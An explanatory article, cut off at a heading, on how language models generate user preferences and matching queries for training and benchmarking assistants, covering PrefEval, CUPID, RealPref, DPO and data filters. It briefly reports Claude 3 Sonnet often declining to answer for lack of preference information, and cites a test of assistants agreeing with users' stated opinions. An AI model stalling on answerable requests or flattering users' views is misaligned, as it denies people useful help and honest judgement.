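# Generating user preferences and matching queries with language models, to train and test instruction-following

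## What preference–query pairs are and why language models write them

A preference–query pair consists of a preference, which is a statement of what a user wants, avoids or needs, and a query, which is a later request from the same user whose answer should change because of the preference. Developers use these pairs to train AI assistants to act on what users have told them, and to test whether they do. Language models, the text-generating systems that power the assistants, now write many of the pairs. Zhang, Liu and August note in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) that most tests of how well models adapt to individual users have relied on synthetic data.

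*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the PrefEval test set, gives one example of a pair. A user tells an assistant about a severe peanut allergy, then later mentions a trip to Thailand and asks for authentic Thai restaurants to try. The query doesn't mention peanuts, but Thai cooking uses them widely, so an assistant that answers as it would for anyone else could easily send this user somewhere unsafe.

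An answer that ignores the preference might list four well-reviewed restaurants in Bangkok and praise the pad thai at one and the satay with peanut sauce at another, which would be a good answer for most travellers. An answer that follows the preference would favour restaurants that can cook without peanuts, warn about dishes that usually contain them, and perhaps suggest carrying a card in Thai that explains the allergy. Under the grading rules of Zhao and colleagues, an answer may still include something that could conflict with the preference, as long as it acknowledges the preference and explains the choice or how to avoid the conflict.

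A conversation is a series of turns (u₁, b₁), …, (uₘ, bₘ), where each u is a user message and each b is the assistant's reply. In a preference–query pair (p, q), the preference p comes up at some point in the conversation, unrelated turns follow, and the query q is the final user message, uₘ. The test concerns only the last reply, bₘ. For the pair to be useful, an answer to q written without knowledge of p should probably break p. Researchers can check this by giving q alone to a model and measuring the share of answers that break p, called the violation rate. For the peanut allergy, a request for Thai restaurants should have a high violation rate. A question about the capital of Thailand would have a rate of zero, so a test full of such questions could not distinguish assistants that use the preference from assistants that have lost it.

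The question about the capital also falls outside the preference's scope, the set of queries it should apply to. The scope of a peanut allergy includes queries about recipes, airline meals and even some skin creams, and its limits are not always obvious.

An allergy is an explicit preference when the user states it. The assistant must infer an implicit preference from the user's choices or remarks. In an implicit example from Zhao and colleagues, the user asks what to bring to an office potluck and picks fruit salad over peanut butter cookies, peanut noodles and peanut brittle. The user also mentions wanting to avoid peanuts, but not having an allergy. The distinction between explicit and implicit preferences can therefore be unclear, and an implicit version may leave out important information.

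Preferences also differ in what they rule out, and therefore in what counts as a violation. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a newer test with 1,300 preference–query pairs, sorts preferences into four types. A negative preference, such as the allergy, excludes one thing and leaves everything else acceptable. An exclusive preference accepts one thing and rejects the rest. A relative preference ranks one option above another, and a positive preference expresses a liking without aversion to the alternatives.

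### Instructions, response pairs and two meanings of "preference"

An ordinary instruction includes its requirement, as in a request for Thai restaurants that can cook without peanuts. If the user splits the same content into a preference p and a query q, the assistant has to retrieve p, recognise that it is relevant to q and apply it without being told to.

This made a large difference for the models of 2024. Zhao and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o followed the preference on 7% of restaurant queries when ten unrelated turns separated the preference from the query. The figure rose to 98% when they added a sentence after the query telling the model to keep its answer consistent with the user's preference, which in effect turned the pair back into an instruction. Later models still show a gap. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5's scores fell as conversations grew longer and as users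 expressed their preferences less directly.

A preference–query pair contains two user messages and no answer. It can also be confused with "preference data", which in the literature on training usually means judgements about answers. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the phrase for data in which one answer to a prompt is preferred to another. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), a "preference pair" consists of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to one prompt. "Response pair" is a clearer name for a prompt with a better and a worse answer.

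The Thai example can supply both a preference–query pair and a response pair built on it. A developer uses the allergy statement and the restaurant request together as the prompt, the peanut-aware answer as the better response, and the generic list as the worse one.

### Generator, student and judge

The generator is the language model that a developer prompts to write preferences, queries or answers. The student is the model that learns from this text. The judge is a language model that grades answers, for instance by checking whether a list of restaurants conflicts with an allergy the user stated.

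One model can hold several of these roles. Zhao and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to write candidate pairs and judge answers, and also tested it. They trained the student, a small open model named Mistral-7B, on answers it had produced with the reminder in place. Guo and colleagues separated the roles further, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as generator and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, although GPT-5, also from OpenAI, was among the models they tested.

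A developer can prompt the generator with or without seed examples. Without them, the prompt only describes the task, such as writing a dietary restriction and a travel question whose usual answer would break it. With them, the prompt also contains a few finished items, such as the peanut pair, and the generator continues the pattern. *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models*, a survey by Nadăs, Diosan and Tomescu (2025), describes both approaches, commonly called zero-shot and few-shot prompting. Either kind of prompt can also include topic details (descriptions, subtopics, attributes or user profiles) that specify what an item should be about.

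### Training on pairs and comparing texts

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies a prompt and a desired answer, and training adjusts the student model's parameters to make each successive word of that answer more probable. For the peanut pair, the prompt is the conversation containing p and q, and the desired answer is the one that takes the peanut preference into account, so the generic list is not used.

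Direct preference optimization, or DPO, uses both answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from an older method that first fits a reward model to human comparisons of answers, and then trains the language model to earn high rewards without drifting far from a reference model. They showed that at the optimum of this problem the reward for an answer can be written in terms of two probabilities, the trained model's and the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. When two answers to the same prompt are compared, that term cancels. What remains is a loss that needs no separate reward model:

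$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\,|\,x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\,|\,x)$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w the better answer and y_l the worse one. The student assigns an answer the probability π_θ, and the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the student made after supervised fine-tuning, assigns it π_ref. The score s(y) is positive when π_θ is higher than π_ref for the answer y, and negative when it is lower. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, β controls how closely the student stays to the reference, and 𝔼 is the average over the dataset.

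At the start of training, the student and the reference are identical, so both answers score zero, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss on each pair is about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the peanut-aware answer by 5 and lowers that of the generic list by 5, the expression inside σ becomes 1, σ(1) is about 0.73 and the loss falls to about 0.31. The method gives most weight to pairs that the student still ranks in the wrong order. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores, so it can fall even while the better answer becomes less probable, as long as the worse answer's log-probability falls by more.

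Developers also need ways to compare texts, both to find duplicates and to match queries with preferences. An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors a and b:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

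Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Cosine distance is one minus this value. Zhang and colleagues averaged this distance across users to measure how varied a dataset's users were. They also caution that similar meaning is not the same as relevance, because a fact about a user can be worded quite unlike a request and still affect how an assistant should answer it.

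ROUGE-L scores how similar the wording of two texts is by finding the longest sequence of words they share in the same order, gaps allowed. It divides the length of that sequence by the length of each text and combines the two fractions into one score between 0 and 1. "I have a severe peanut allergy" and "I have a severe shellfish allergy" share five of six words in order and score 0.83. "Groundnuts could kill me" scores 0 against the peanut sentence. A filter based on ROUGE-L would therefore treat two different allergies as near-duplicates and miss a duplicate written in different words.

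### Origins in Self-Instruct and model-written evaluations

*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) is an early and influential case of a model writing its own training data. The researchers began with a pool of 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. At each step they showed GPT-3 eight instructions from the pool, six by humans and two by the model, and had it write new ones. They added a new instruction to the pool only if its ROUGE-L score against every existing instruction was below 0.7. The model then wrote inputs and outputs for each task. This produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked instances.

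In a sample of 200 instances from this data, 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 54% of the instances were sound in every part. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on the data still raised its ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with reference answers on a scale of 100, from 6.8 to 39.9 on unfamiliar tasks. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human annotations and private user data, scored 40.8. A model can learn the general form of a good reply even from a flawed instruction. Flaws in preference–query pairs probably do more harm, since a model can't learn to follow a preference from a query that the preference has no bearing on.

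In this experiment, the same model generated the training data and was trained on it, but researchers soon began using separate models. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) recounts that Alpaca used the Self-Instruct method to produce new queries but took the answers from a stronger OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. Wang and colleagues had already found that this helped. Their student model did 10% better when trained on outputs that a later version of InstructGPT had rewritten.

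Perez and colleagues applied the same idea to testing in 2022, when they introduced model-written evaluations. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) follows their design in its 4,950 prompts, in which a user states an opinion and then asks the assistant to agree. Like a preference–query pair, each prompt contains a statement about the user followed by a question, but here the user's opinion should not sway the assistant's judgement. An assistant that let every user statement shape its answers would do well on the peanut pair but badly on these prompts.

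### Why developers generate preferences instead of collecting them

Real records of what people do and ask for are sparse, incomplete and hard to obtain for privacy reasons, according to *LUNAR* (2026), a benchmark that uses anonymised logs from a commercial platform only as anchors for synthetic histories. Preferences can also be hard to infer from the records that do exist, because users rarely rate answers explicitly and their reactions may be ambiguous or inconsistent from one turn to the next, as *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

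Asking people for their preferences is slow. *PowerLens* (2026), a study of phone power settings, needed to know what five kinds of user would want in each of 48 tasks at three battery states. Collecting answers for all 720 scenarios would have taken 180 hours, at about 15 minutes each, so the researchers had a language model help produce them. Generating data can also save money. In a GPT-3-era comparison cited by Nadăs and colleagues, human labels for 3,000 movie-review sentences cost between $221 and $300, while the same number of examples from GPT-3 cost about $14. However, a classifier trained on the human-labelled set reached 88% accuracy, compared with 76% for one trained on twice as many GPT-3 examples.

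Even a large collection of real preferences would contain few ready-made tests. Zhang and colleagues took attributes that a model had extracted from real users' chats, paired the users with new prompts, and asked annotators whether each attribute should affect the answer. The annotators marked only about 20% of the attributes as relevant, even though a filter had already removed combinations of user and prompt with fewer than two potentially relevant attributes. In a good test, a generic answer must also be likely to break the preference, so suitable pairs are presumably rarer still.

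A language model can write a query to fit a given preference, and developers can also control the rest of the item. *CUPID* (2025), a test of preferences that change with context, uses generated conversations so that its developers can set the difficulty, vary the tasks, and ensure that each conversation reveals enough for a model to infer the preference. Conversations with real users may not reveal enough. However, the paper acknowledges that its synthetic users may not fully represent how real users behave.

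## How a pipeline turns topics into preferences and queries

Developers generate preference–query pairs with a pipeline, a fixed sequence of prompts and filters in which each step works on the output of the one before. They can't keep every pair a model generates, because some queries will reveal the preference, others will be unrelated to it, and for many the usual answer will happen to respect the preference anyway. Zhao and colleagues, who described their pipeline in detail, started with 20 topics, generated roughly 10,000 candidate pairs, cut these to about 3,000, and chose 1,000 for PrefEval.

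### From 20 topics to 10,000 candidates

The researchers first selected 20 topics on which people often ask chatbots for advice or recommendations. Four are about travel (restaurants, hotels, activities and transport), four about entertainment, four about lifestyle and four about shopping. The other four are learning styles, educational resources, work style and pet ownership. With help from Claude 3, they wrote a detailed description and a list of subtopics for each topic, so that the preferences would cover it broadly.

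They then had Claude 3 Sonnet write about 10,000 pairs, an average of 500 per topic. Each item had an explicit preference, a query, and an explanation of why the query is hard to answer without breaking the preference. In one item, a user refuses to use ride-sharing services and later asks for the best way to get around Chicago during a conference. According to the explanation, Uber and Lyft are popular options in many cities, so the assistant should look into public transport, taxis or rental cars. An explanation like this gives a reviewer a specific claim to check, since the pair would be weak if ride-sharing weren't an obvious answer to the query.

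The prompt also included constraints meant to exclude unethical content. It required output in JSON, a structured data format, so that later steps could handle the preference, query and explanation separately.

### What the filters remove, and what they distort

Human labellers and two models, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, assessed the candidates. The labellers discarded three kinds of invalid pair. Suppose a user can't eat gluten:

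- If the user asks where to find the best fresh sourdough, the query contradicts the preference.
- If the user asks for gluten-free restaurants in Rome, the query already contains the preference, and the assistant has nothing to remember.
- If the user asks where to have dinner but doesn't name a city, the assistant lacks the information to answer.

These rules make grading easier, but real users write all three kinds of query. Someone who avoids gluten may want sourdough for a guest, and the assistant should then set the preference aside. Because the labellers removed such cases, an assistant that applied every preference to every query would not be penalised on PrefEval. They also removed vague queries, to which a good assistant would respond with a question. The grading discourages such questions too, because it counts an answer that only asks for more information as unhelpful. The labellers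 had to use some discretion in deciding which queries were too vague. For example, they kept the peanut query, which names Thailand but no city.

The second filter used the violation rate, which Zhao and colleagues calculated from five language models' answers to the query alone. For N answers a₁, …, a_N to the query q, the violation rate is

$$v(p,q) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\,a_i \text{ breaks } p\,]$$

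where the term in the sum is 1 if the answer breaks the preference p and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the gluten-avoiding user asks for must-try local restaurants in Rome. If four of the models recommend ordinary pizzerias and trattorias, and the fifth happens to list only places with gluten-free menus, the violation rate is 4/5, or 0.8. The researchers gave priority to pairs with higher rates.

Five answers, one per model, give only a rough estimate of how often models break the preference in a pair, since the measured rate can take only six values. If the true rate is 0.5, four or more of five independent answers will break the preference about 19% of the time. A filter that favours the highest scores among thousands of pairs will therefore let through some that are easier than their scores indicate.

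The rate also depends on how long the answers are. PrefEval's grading rules count an answer as a violation if it contains even one conflicting recommendation and doesn't acknowledge the preference. Suppose each restaurant a model names has a 20% chance of conflicting with the preference, independently of the others. A list of five will then contain at least one conflict 67% of the time, and a list of ten 89% of the time. If the filter used the same rule, it favoured queries that invite long lists.

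A more basic problem is that the filter selects for the weaknesses of five models, which Zhao and colleagues do not name. One PrefEval user refuses to drive anything but electric cars and asks for a car that offers luxury and performance. If the five models usually recommended petrol cars, this pair of preference and query would get a high violation rate. A later model that tends to name electric cars first would pass without remembering anything about the user. The selection can also make models that resemble the five score lower than models with other tendencies, even if all are equally good at using preferences.

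For the third filter, the researchers gave a language model a prompt with 50 examples labelled by people and had it rate each pair on the same two scales. The first scale measured how easily an assistant that doesn't know the preference would violate it (high, medium or low). The second measured how much reasoning an assistant that knows the preference needs to follow it (high or low). For example, one user in PrefEval has a phobia of birds and asks for an interactive pet for an apartment. An assistant that recalls the phobia only has to leave out birds such as parrots, so the reasoning difficulty is presumably low. Another user avoids silicones and asks for a makeup primer. The assistant must also know that many primers contain silicones, and which ones don't.

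With 50 examples across 20 topics, the rater had only two or three per topic to guide its ratings. It may also have missed difficulties that the labellers hadn't thought of. Zhao and colleagues revised the prompt and the choice of examples several times until they considered the ratings reliable, but they don't report how often the ratings matched people's ratings on new pairs.

Together, the filters favour sharp clashes, such as a peanut allergy and Thai food, or a dislike of historic hotels and a trip to Rome. These clashes help expose assistants that ignore preferences, but they also make PrefEval's failure rate a poor measure of how often an assistant fails people in ordinary use, where most requests don't conflict so directly with something the user has said.

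The researchers chose about 50 pairs per topic by hand from the roughly 3,000 that remained. Judging from the scores they report for each topic, the number of pairs ranges from 31 on learning styles to 62 on shows. A single answer therefore changes the learning styles score by about three percentage points, so small differences between models on one topic mean little.

### Two implicit versions of each preference

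PrefEval contains 3,000 items because each of the 1,000 preferences appears in three forms. The final query is the same in all three, so the set has 1,000 distinct queries.

In the first implicit form, the user reveals the preference by making a choice. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote a simpler query on a related subject, then four options, only one of which fits the preference. In the conversation, the user picks that option, and the assistant acknowledges the choice without restating the preference. For example, when a user dislikes pixel art in games, the assistant suggests Undertale, Horizon Zero Dawn, Stardew Valley and Celeste. The user picks Horizon Zero Dawn and says the others don't appeal.

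An assistant could infer the dislike of pixel art from this, because the three rejected games share that style, but it could equally infer that the user likes big-budget or open-world games. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a choice among four options doesn't guarantee a correct inference, but argue that such errors are tolerable because the strongest method reached about 90% when few turns separated the preference from the query. Other conversations reveal too much. In one example, the assistant closes by calling a salad bar a great gluten-free choice, stating a preference that the user was supposed to reveal only by choosing.

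The second implicit form hides the preference in a conversation about something else. The researchers had found that a model expanding a preference into a long conversation tends to mention it repeatedly, which makes the test easier. They therefore used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to create 100 personas (short descriptions of people) unrelated to the 20 topics. They randomly assigned one to each preference, making sure that the two didn't conflict, and had the model write a multi-turn conversation focused on the persona's concerns. In one, a school librarian asks about reading events, children's novels and a trip to a bookstore, and mentions in passing a need for gluten-free snacks because of a severe intolerance.

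The librarian states the need outright, so the difficulty is noticing it among other matters. In the pixel-art conversation, the assistant has to work out what the rejected options have in common. PrefEval classifies both preferences as implicit, although recognizing them requires different abilities.

The researchers separated the preference from the query by inserting turns from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations between people and 25 language models. The longest resulting conversations contain about 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process.

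### Starting from instructions

PrefEval's pipeline starts with a topic and generates the preference and query together. In *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) started with existing instructions and had a model write preferences to go with them. Their training dataset, the Multifaceted Collection, uses 65,653 instructions from other datasets, left after they filtered out duplicates and instructions that already specified a preference in a similar form.

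The researchers wrote the first preferences themselves, in a hierarchy. The top level has four dimensions along which answers can differ: style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. These are divided into 18 subdimensions, such as format or creativity, which are divided into 107 values. Each value describes a quality that a good answer might have. A preference set combines values from different dimensions.

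For each instruction, GPT-4 Turbo wrote three new preference sets suited to the task, each time with a randomly chosen set as an example. It then used three of 50 hand-written messages as a guide to turn each new set into a system message, a text placed before the conversation that tells the model how to behave. Finally, for each message, it wrote an answer that complied with it. This produced 196,956 distinct system messages containing 797,904 distinct values, about four per message. The number of subdimensions grew from 18 to 6,027.

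The same material yields pairs of responses to each instruction. The better response is written for the given system message and the worse one for a different message, though the worse one may be a good answer for another user. A model trained on these pairs has to take the system message into account to succeed, because learning what good answers look like in general isn't enough. Lee and colleagues used the collection to train a family of models called Janus.

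This method can produce preferences for any request that people have made, and those requests are more varied than 20 topics of advice. However, it doesn't ensure that a preference changes the answer. In Lee and colleagues' explanatory example, the instruction asks for a Python function that compares the lengths of two strings. The preference set has a value from each dimension, and the harmlessness value concerns the ethics of code, which has almost no bearing on this function. A violation-rate filter would probably have removed this value, since a model that had never seen it would hardly ever violate it.

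People wrote the 107 values and the 50 system messages. For a separate test set, the researchers wrote three new system messages for each of 315 instructions with a model's help, and kept 921 of the resulting 945 items after human annotators reviewed them. Reading all of the nearly 200,000 messages in the training set would have been a far larger job.

### Starting from a person's circumstances

Unlike PrefEval, whose preferences are supposed to hold everywhere, *CUPID* uses preferences that depend on the situation, so its pipeline generates the situation first. One of its users is a chemistry teacher who wants mostly visual demonstrations in the slides for a regular class, but mostly written explanations in those for an advanced class.

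The pipeline starts with short descriptions from PersonaHub, a public collection of a billion personas. A few occupations dominated the collection, so the developers picked 115 occupation words by hand and sampled from those. They combined each description with a career level, personality traits, personal values and a decision-making style, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet expand the result. This produced 252 personas.

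For each persona, the model wrote eight context factors, which are people, objects, places or activities that affect what the person wants, and a preference for each. Two of the eight had to be similar but have opposite preferences, like the teacher's two sets of slides. The model then planned 13 sessions in which the persona seeks help from an AI assistant. Planning them all at once kept the story consistent. Because the model often included the preference in the opening request, the developers had it write each request twice, first with the preference and then without.

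Two models then simulated each session. GPT-4o played the user, scored the assistant's answers from 1 to 10 against the preference, and gave indirect feedback, such as pointing out a flaw instead of stating the preference. The conversation ended when an answer scored 10. The developers chose a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, as the assistant because it needed more attempts to satisfy the user, and each failed attempt produced another hint about the preference.

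The developers assembled three test items from each persona's sessions, for a total of 756. Each item contains eight earlier sessions and a new request. In the "consistent" version, earlier sessions with the same context factor reveal the preference. The "contrastive" version adds sessions with the similar factor and the opposite preference. In the "changing" version, the user once held the opposite preference about the same factor.

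A model first extracted the relevant messages so that human annotators didn't have to read whole conversations. The annotators then checked whether the conversations expressed every part of the preference and whether the new request revealed it. The developers revised about 9% of the items afterwards. Annotators gave the new requests an average of 4.08 out of 5 for realism, but this rating doesn't cover the feedback that GPT-4o wrote in the user's role. Real users may be blunter, or may give up long before an answer scores 10.

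*Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models* describes a later pipeline with messier simulated users. The model that plays the user sees only some of the persona's features, and a third model adds noise such as spelling errors. The pipeline rewrites only half of the opening requests in the persona's style, since people often make plain requests that reveal nothing about themselves. A turn counts as successful if the simulated user doesn't ask for a correction. This labels the turn without anyone grading the answer, but a real user who doesn't ask for a correction may have lost patience instead.

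### Starting from a user profile

RealPref, the test by Guo and colleagues, first describes a person and then derives preferences from that person's life. The researchers sampled 150 personas from PersonaHub and removed the unnatural ones by hand. GPT-4.1 expanded the remaining 137 into profiles with details such as age, education, occupation and marital status, and the researchers kept 100 after a second manual check.

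For each profile, the model drew on a pool of 37 subtopics to write 12 life events and 12 preferences. Each preference comes with an event that explains how it arose. For example, one user gave up sugary drinks and snacks after they left her sluggish at a beauty workshop. The researchers kept ten preferences per user after checks by people and a model.

The prompt required preferences that an assistant couldn't guess. It ruled out clichés such as disliking fast food and called for some preferences that are unhealthy or unconventional, such as enjoying fast food late at night. If every user in a test wants healthy, sensible things, an assistant that always gives healthy, sensible advice will appear to know its users well.

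Each user also has three generalised preferences, for a total of 13. These three never come up in conversation, and the assistant must infer them from the others. Guo and colleagues required the inferences to stay within neighbouring areas of life and checked by hand that each was reasonable, but some are still debatable. For example, GPT-4.1 inferred that a user who liked street food, quirky hotels and unusual makeup would dislike formulaic blockbusters, although many people who like street food also like blockbusters.

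The ten original preferences each appear in four forms. The user may state the preference directly, mention it in a conversation about something else, or imply it through a rhetorical question, a metaphor or an emotional reaction. In the fourth form, the evidence is spread over several sessions, and no single session is supposed to be enough to infer the preference. For example, one user plans to try the gym, later reports being unable to stick to it, and then enjoys a group dance class. PrefEval's librarian would fall under the second form, which RealPref counts as explicit.

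Guo and colleagues also checked the finished items with what they call the easy test, in which people saw only the conversation that implies a preference and then answered a multiple-choice question about it. They were right on 98% of the items with stylistic hints and 96% of those with evidence from several sessions, so the conversations contain the necessary information.

The blind test reversed this. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, answered the questions without seeing any conversation. Guessing would score about 25% on questions with four options, but the model scored 56%. The researchers suspect that the correct option often stands out. For example, for a user who finds gym routines monotonous, three options describe structured workouts and the fourth describes dancing at community events. A model can pick the odd one out without knowing about the user. When the researchers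 showed one option at a time and asked whether it would suit the user, the blind score was 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

PrefEval's multiple-choice version also has one option that fits the preference and three that break it, so it may well have the same flaw. A high violation rate does not prevent this, because the rate is measured on answers that a model writes freely, and the odd option stands out only when the options are side by side.

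Guo and colleagues also compared the quality of their data with PrefEval's. People who had not seen RealPref before judged 100 pairs, each containing one item from each dataset, without knowing which was which. They rated the RealPref item more consistent and plausible in 69% of cases and the PrefEval item in 13%, with the rest tied. The researchers acknowledge that they used a newer generator than PrefEval did, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from starting with a profile.

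### How models have scored

PrefEval's published scores are for models from 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest. The table gives the percentage of explicit preferences that two of these models followed, averaged over the 20 topics. The "Reminder" column shows scores with the added sentence about the user's preference. "Retrieval" means that the prompt included the five earlier exchanges that an embedding model found most similar to the query.

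| Model | Turns between preference and query | No help | Reminder | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 10 | 13.4 | 99.0 | 92.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 70 | 7.8 | 86.8 | 77.7 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 300 | 8.1 | 54.9 | 69.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10 | 15.8 | 91.7 | 84.7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70 | 8.8 | 48.3 | 63.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 300 | 7.5 | 31.8 | 51.4 |

After ten turns, Claude 3 Sonnet could find and use the preference almost every time when told to, but it rarely did so otherwise. After 300 turns, it also had trouble finding the preference, and retrieval helped more than a reminder. Zhao and colleagues say that most models scored below 10% at ten turns without help, but their own averages for the six main models range from 9.7% to 17.4%.

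The scores without help hardly changed between 70 and 300 turns. Both models had probably reached the floor, the score of a model that has lost the preference and follows it only by chance. The floor equals one minus the violation rate, less any answers that fail for other reasons, so a floor of about 8% fits a set that the researchers had filtered for high violation rates. The floor also varies by topic. At 300 turns, Claude 3 Sonnet scored 1.7% on travel activities but 20.9% on pets, perhaps because a model that no longer takes a user's phobia of birds into account may still suggest a cat. Comparing scores across topics is therefore misleading without the model's scores on the queries alone.

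OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model that worked through a problem before answering, did much better on restaurant preferences, the only topic on which the researchers tested it. It followed 50% of them at ten turns without help, compared with 7% for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. With a reminder, it still followed 98% at 300 turns, compared with 23% for GPT-4o.

Implicit preferences were generally harder to follow. With a reminder and 70 turns between the preference and the query, Claude 3 Sonnet followed 87% of explicit preferences but only 66% of those implied in a persona's conversation. At 300 turns the rates were nearly equal, at 55% and 56%, presumably because finding either kind of preference had become the main difficulty.

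The types of error also changed when the models had help. Without it, most failures were generic answers that took no account of the preference. With a reminder or a similar prompt, models sometimes made up a preference, or recalled the right one but then violated it. Claude 3 Sonnet often declined to answer, saying that it lacked information about the user's preferences. Adding more preferences to the conversation, even contradictory ones, usually made models more likely to follow the one under test. Zhao and colleagues suggest that repeated mentions draw the model's attention to preferences in general.

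The *CUPID* scores date from early 2025. The main task was to state the preference that applies to a new request, given the eight earlier sessions. GPT-4o split both the true and the inferred preference into checklists and compared them. Suppose the true preference has three parts, and a model lists four, of which two are right. Its precision, the share of its list that is right, is 2/4. Its recall, the share of the true list that it found, is 2/3. The F1 score combines the two:

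$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.67}{0.5 + 0.67} \approx 0.57$$

Of the ten models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, with an F1 of 55.8 out of 100, and Mistral 7B scored lowest, with 28.6. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose to 76.3 when the developers showed it only the sessions in which the relevant preference came up, so much of the difficulty was in identifying those sessions. In a sample of 50 poor answers by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, 86% used a preference from the wrong context.

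Models did best on the items in which the user's preference had changed, which surprised the developers. They found that models relied heavily on the most recent sessions, which in these items show the current preference. The high score is therefore partly due to how the pipeline arranges the sessions, and doesn't show that models are good at tracking changes in preference.

Writing a suitable answer was easier than inferring the preference from the history. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers scored 9.6 out of 10 for fitting the preference when the developers supplied it, and 7.2 when the model had to infer it.

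RealPref includes newer models, and two from 2025, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, scored well above the others when models had to write their own answers. Both scored lower when preferences were less explicit, but this had no consistent effect on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-235B. Guo and colleagues suggest that these last two models weren't actively using preferences in the first place.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the only 2026 model in RealPref, scored lower than the older GPT-5 mini (68% versus 82%) on a 30% sample of the true-or-false questions, with the evidence spread over several sessions. For comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had scored 55% on such questions without seeing any conversation.

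Part of the remaining gap depends on the software around the model. Guo and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B either the five most similar earlier exchanges or notes from Mem0, a memory system that extracts and stores information across sessions. A judge rated from 1 to 5 how well the answers recognised the preference. For preferences users had stated directly, the two methods were about equal, at 4.45 and 4.48. When the evidence was spread over several sessions, retrieval fell to 3.70 and Mem0 only to 4.29. Retrieval by similarity can miss a session about a failed attempt at the gym if the later query doesn't resemble it, whereas a memory system can record the conclusion before the query arrives.

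Tests on newer models have also begun to use evidence from real people. *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in conversation, includes a loosely related task in which models predict how people rank different replies. The best of eleven models, Claude Opus 4.7, ordered 65% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Five of the models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced rankings that had a slight negative correlation with people's rankings. *JARVIS-Bench* (November 2026) is closer to PrefEval and RealPref. It tests whether 54 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, can infer implicit preferences from the daily records of 42 real users.

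## What examples and topic details in the prompt do to quality

Seed examples show a generator the form and difficulty of a good item, while topic details specify its subject, as PrefEval's topic descriptions and the Multifaceted Collection's hand-written values did. An example can also suggest a subject, as one about peanuts and Thai food does, but examples and details tend to cause different problems. Most of the evidence on both comes from other kinds of text, such as model-written reviews and news articles used to train classifiers.

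### Three prompts for the same task

The simplest prompt contains only an instruction:

> Write a preference that a user might tell an assistant, and a later query whose usual answer would break it. The query must not mention the preference.

A generator might return the preference "I'm vegetarian" with the query "What should I cook tonight?" (This output and the two below are illustrative.) The pair is valid, but the prompt is the same on every call, so the generator will probably keep writing about vegetarians.

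The second prompt adds seed examples:

> [The same instruction.] Here are two examples. Preference: I have a severe peanut allergy. Query: Which Thai restaurants do you recommend? Preference: I refuse to use ride-sharing services. Query: What's the best way to get around Chicago?

With examples in the prompt, the generator might return the preference "I have a severe shellfish allergy" and the query "Which restaurants in Lisbon should I try?" Like the examples, the query is more specific and conflicts more sharply with the preference. However, the generator has also copied the allergy, the restaurants and the travel from the examples.

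The third prompt has topic details instead:

> [The same instruction.] Topic: pets. Subtopic: choosing an animal for a small flat. User: a nurse who works nights. Keep the query under 15 words.

This might produce "I sleep during the day, so I can't have a pet that's noisy then" and "Which pets do well in a small flat?" Many answers would include budgies, which chatter in daylight and so conflict with the preference. The subject is new, and a developer can keep getting new subjects by changing the details for each call. Without an example, though, the generator may get the form wrong and write a query that asks for a quiet pet, which reveals the preference.

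A clean comparison requires prompts that differ in only one respect, but many studies change several things at once. *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026), which covers text generation in languages with little training data, used a prompt asking for a review with a given sentiment in a given language. The version with examples added only the words "based on examples" and five samples.

### What counts as quality

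A preference–query pair is valid if it would pass filters like PrefEval's. Researchers usually measure the diversity of the whole set by average cosine similarity or by counting repeated phrases. They may also measure how closely the generated items match real ones in content and style. Most of the studies below then train a model on the generated items and test it on real ones.

A dataset can score well on one of these measures and badly on another. Its queries could be diverse but useless because they have no bearing on their preferences, or its pairs could all be valid but about allergies.

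### Prompts with and without examples

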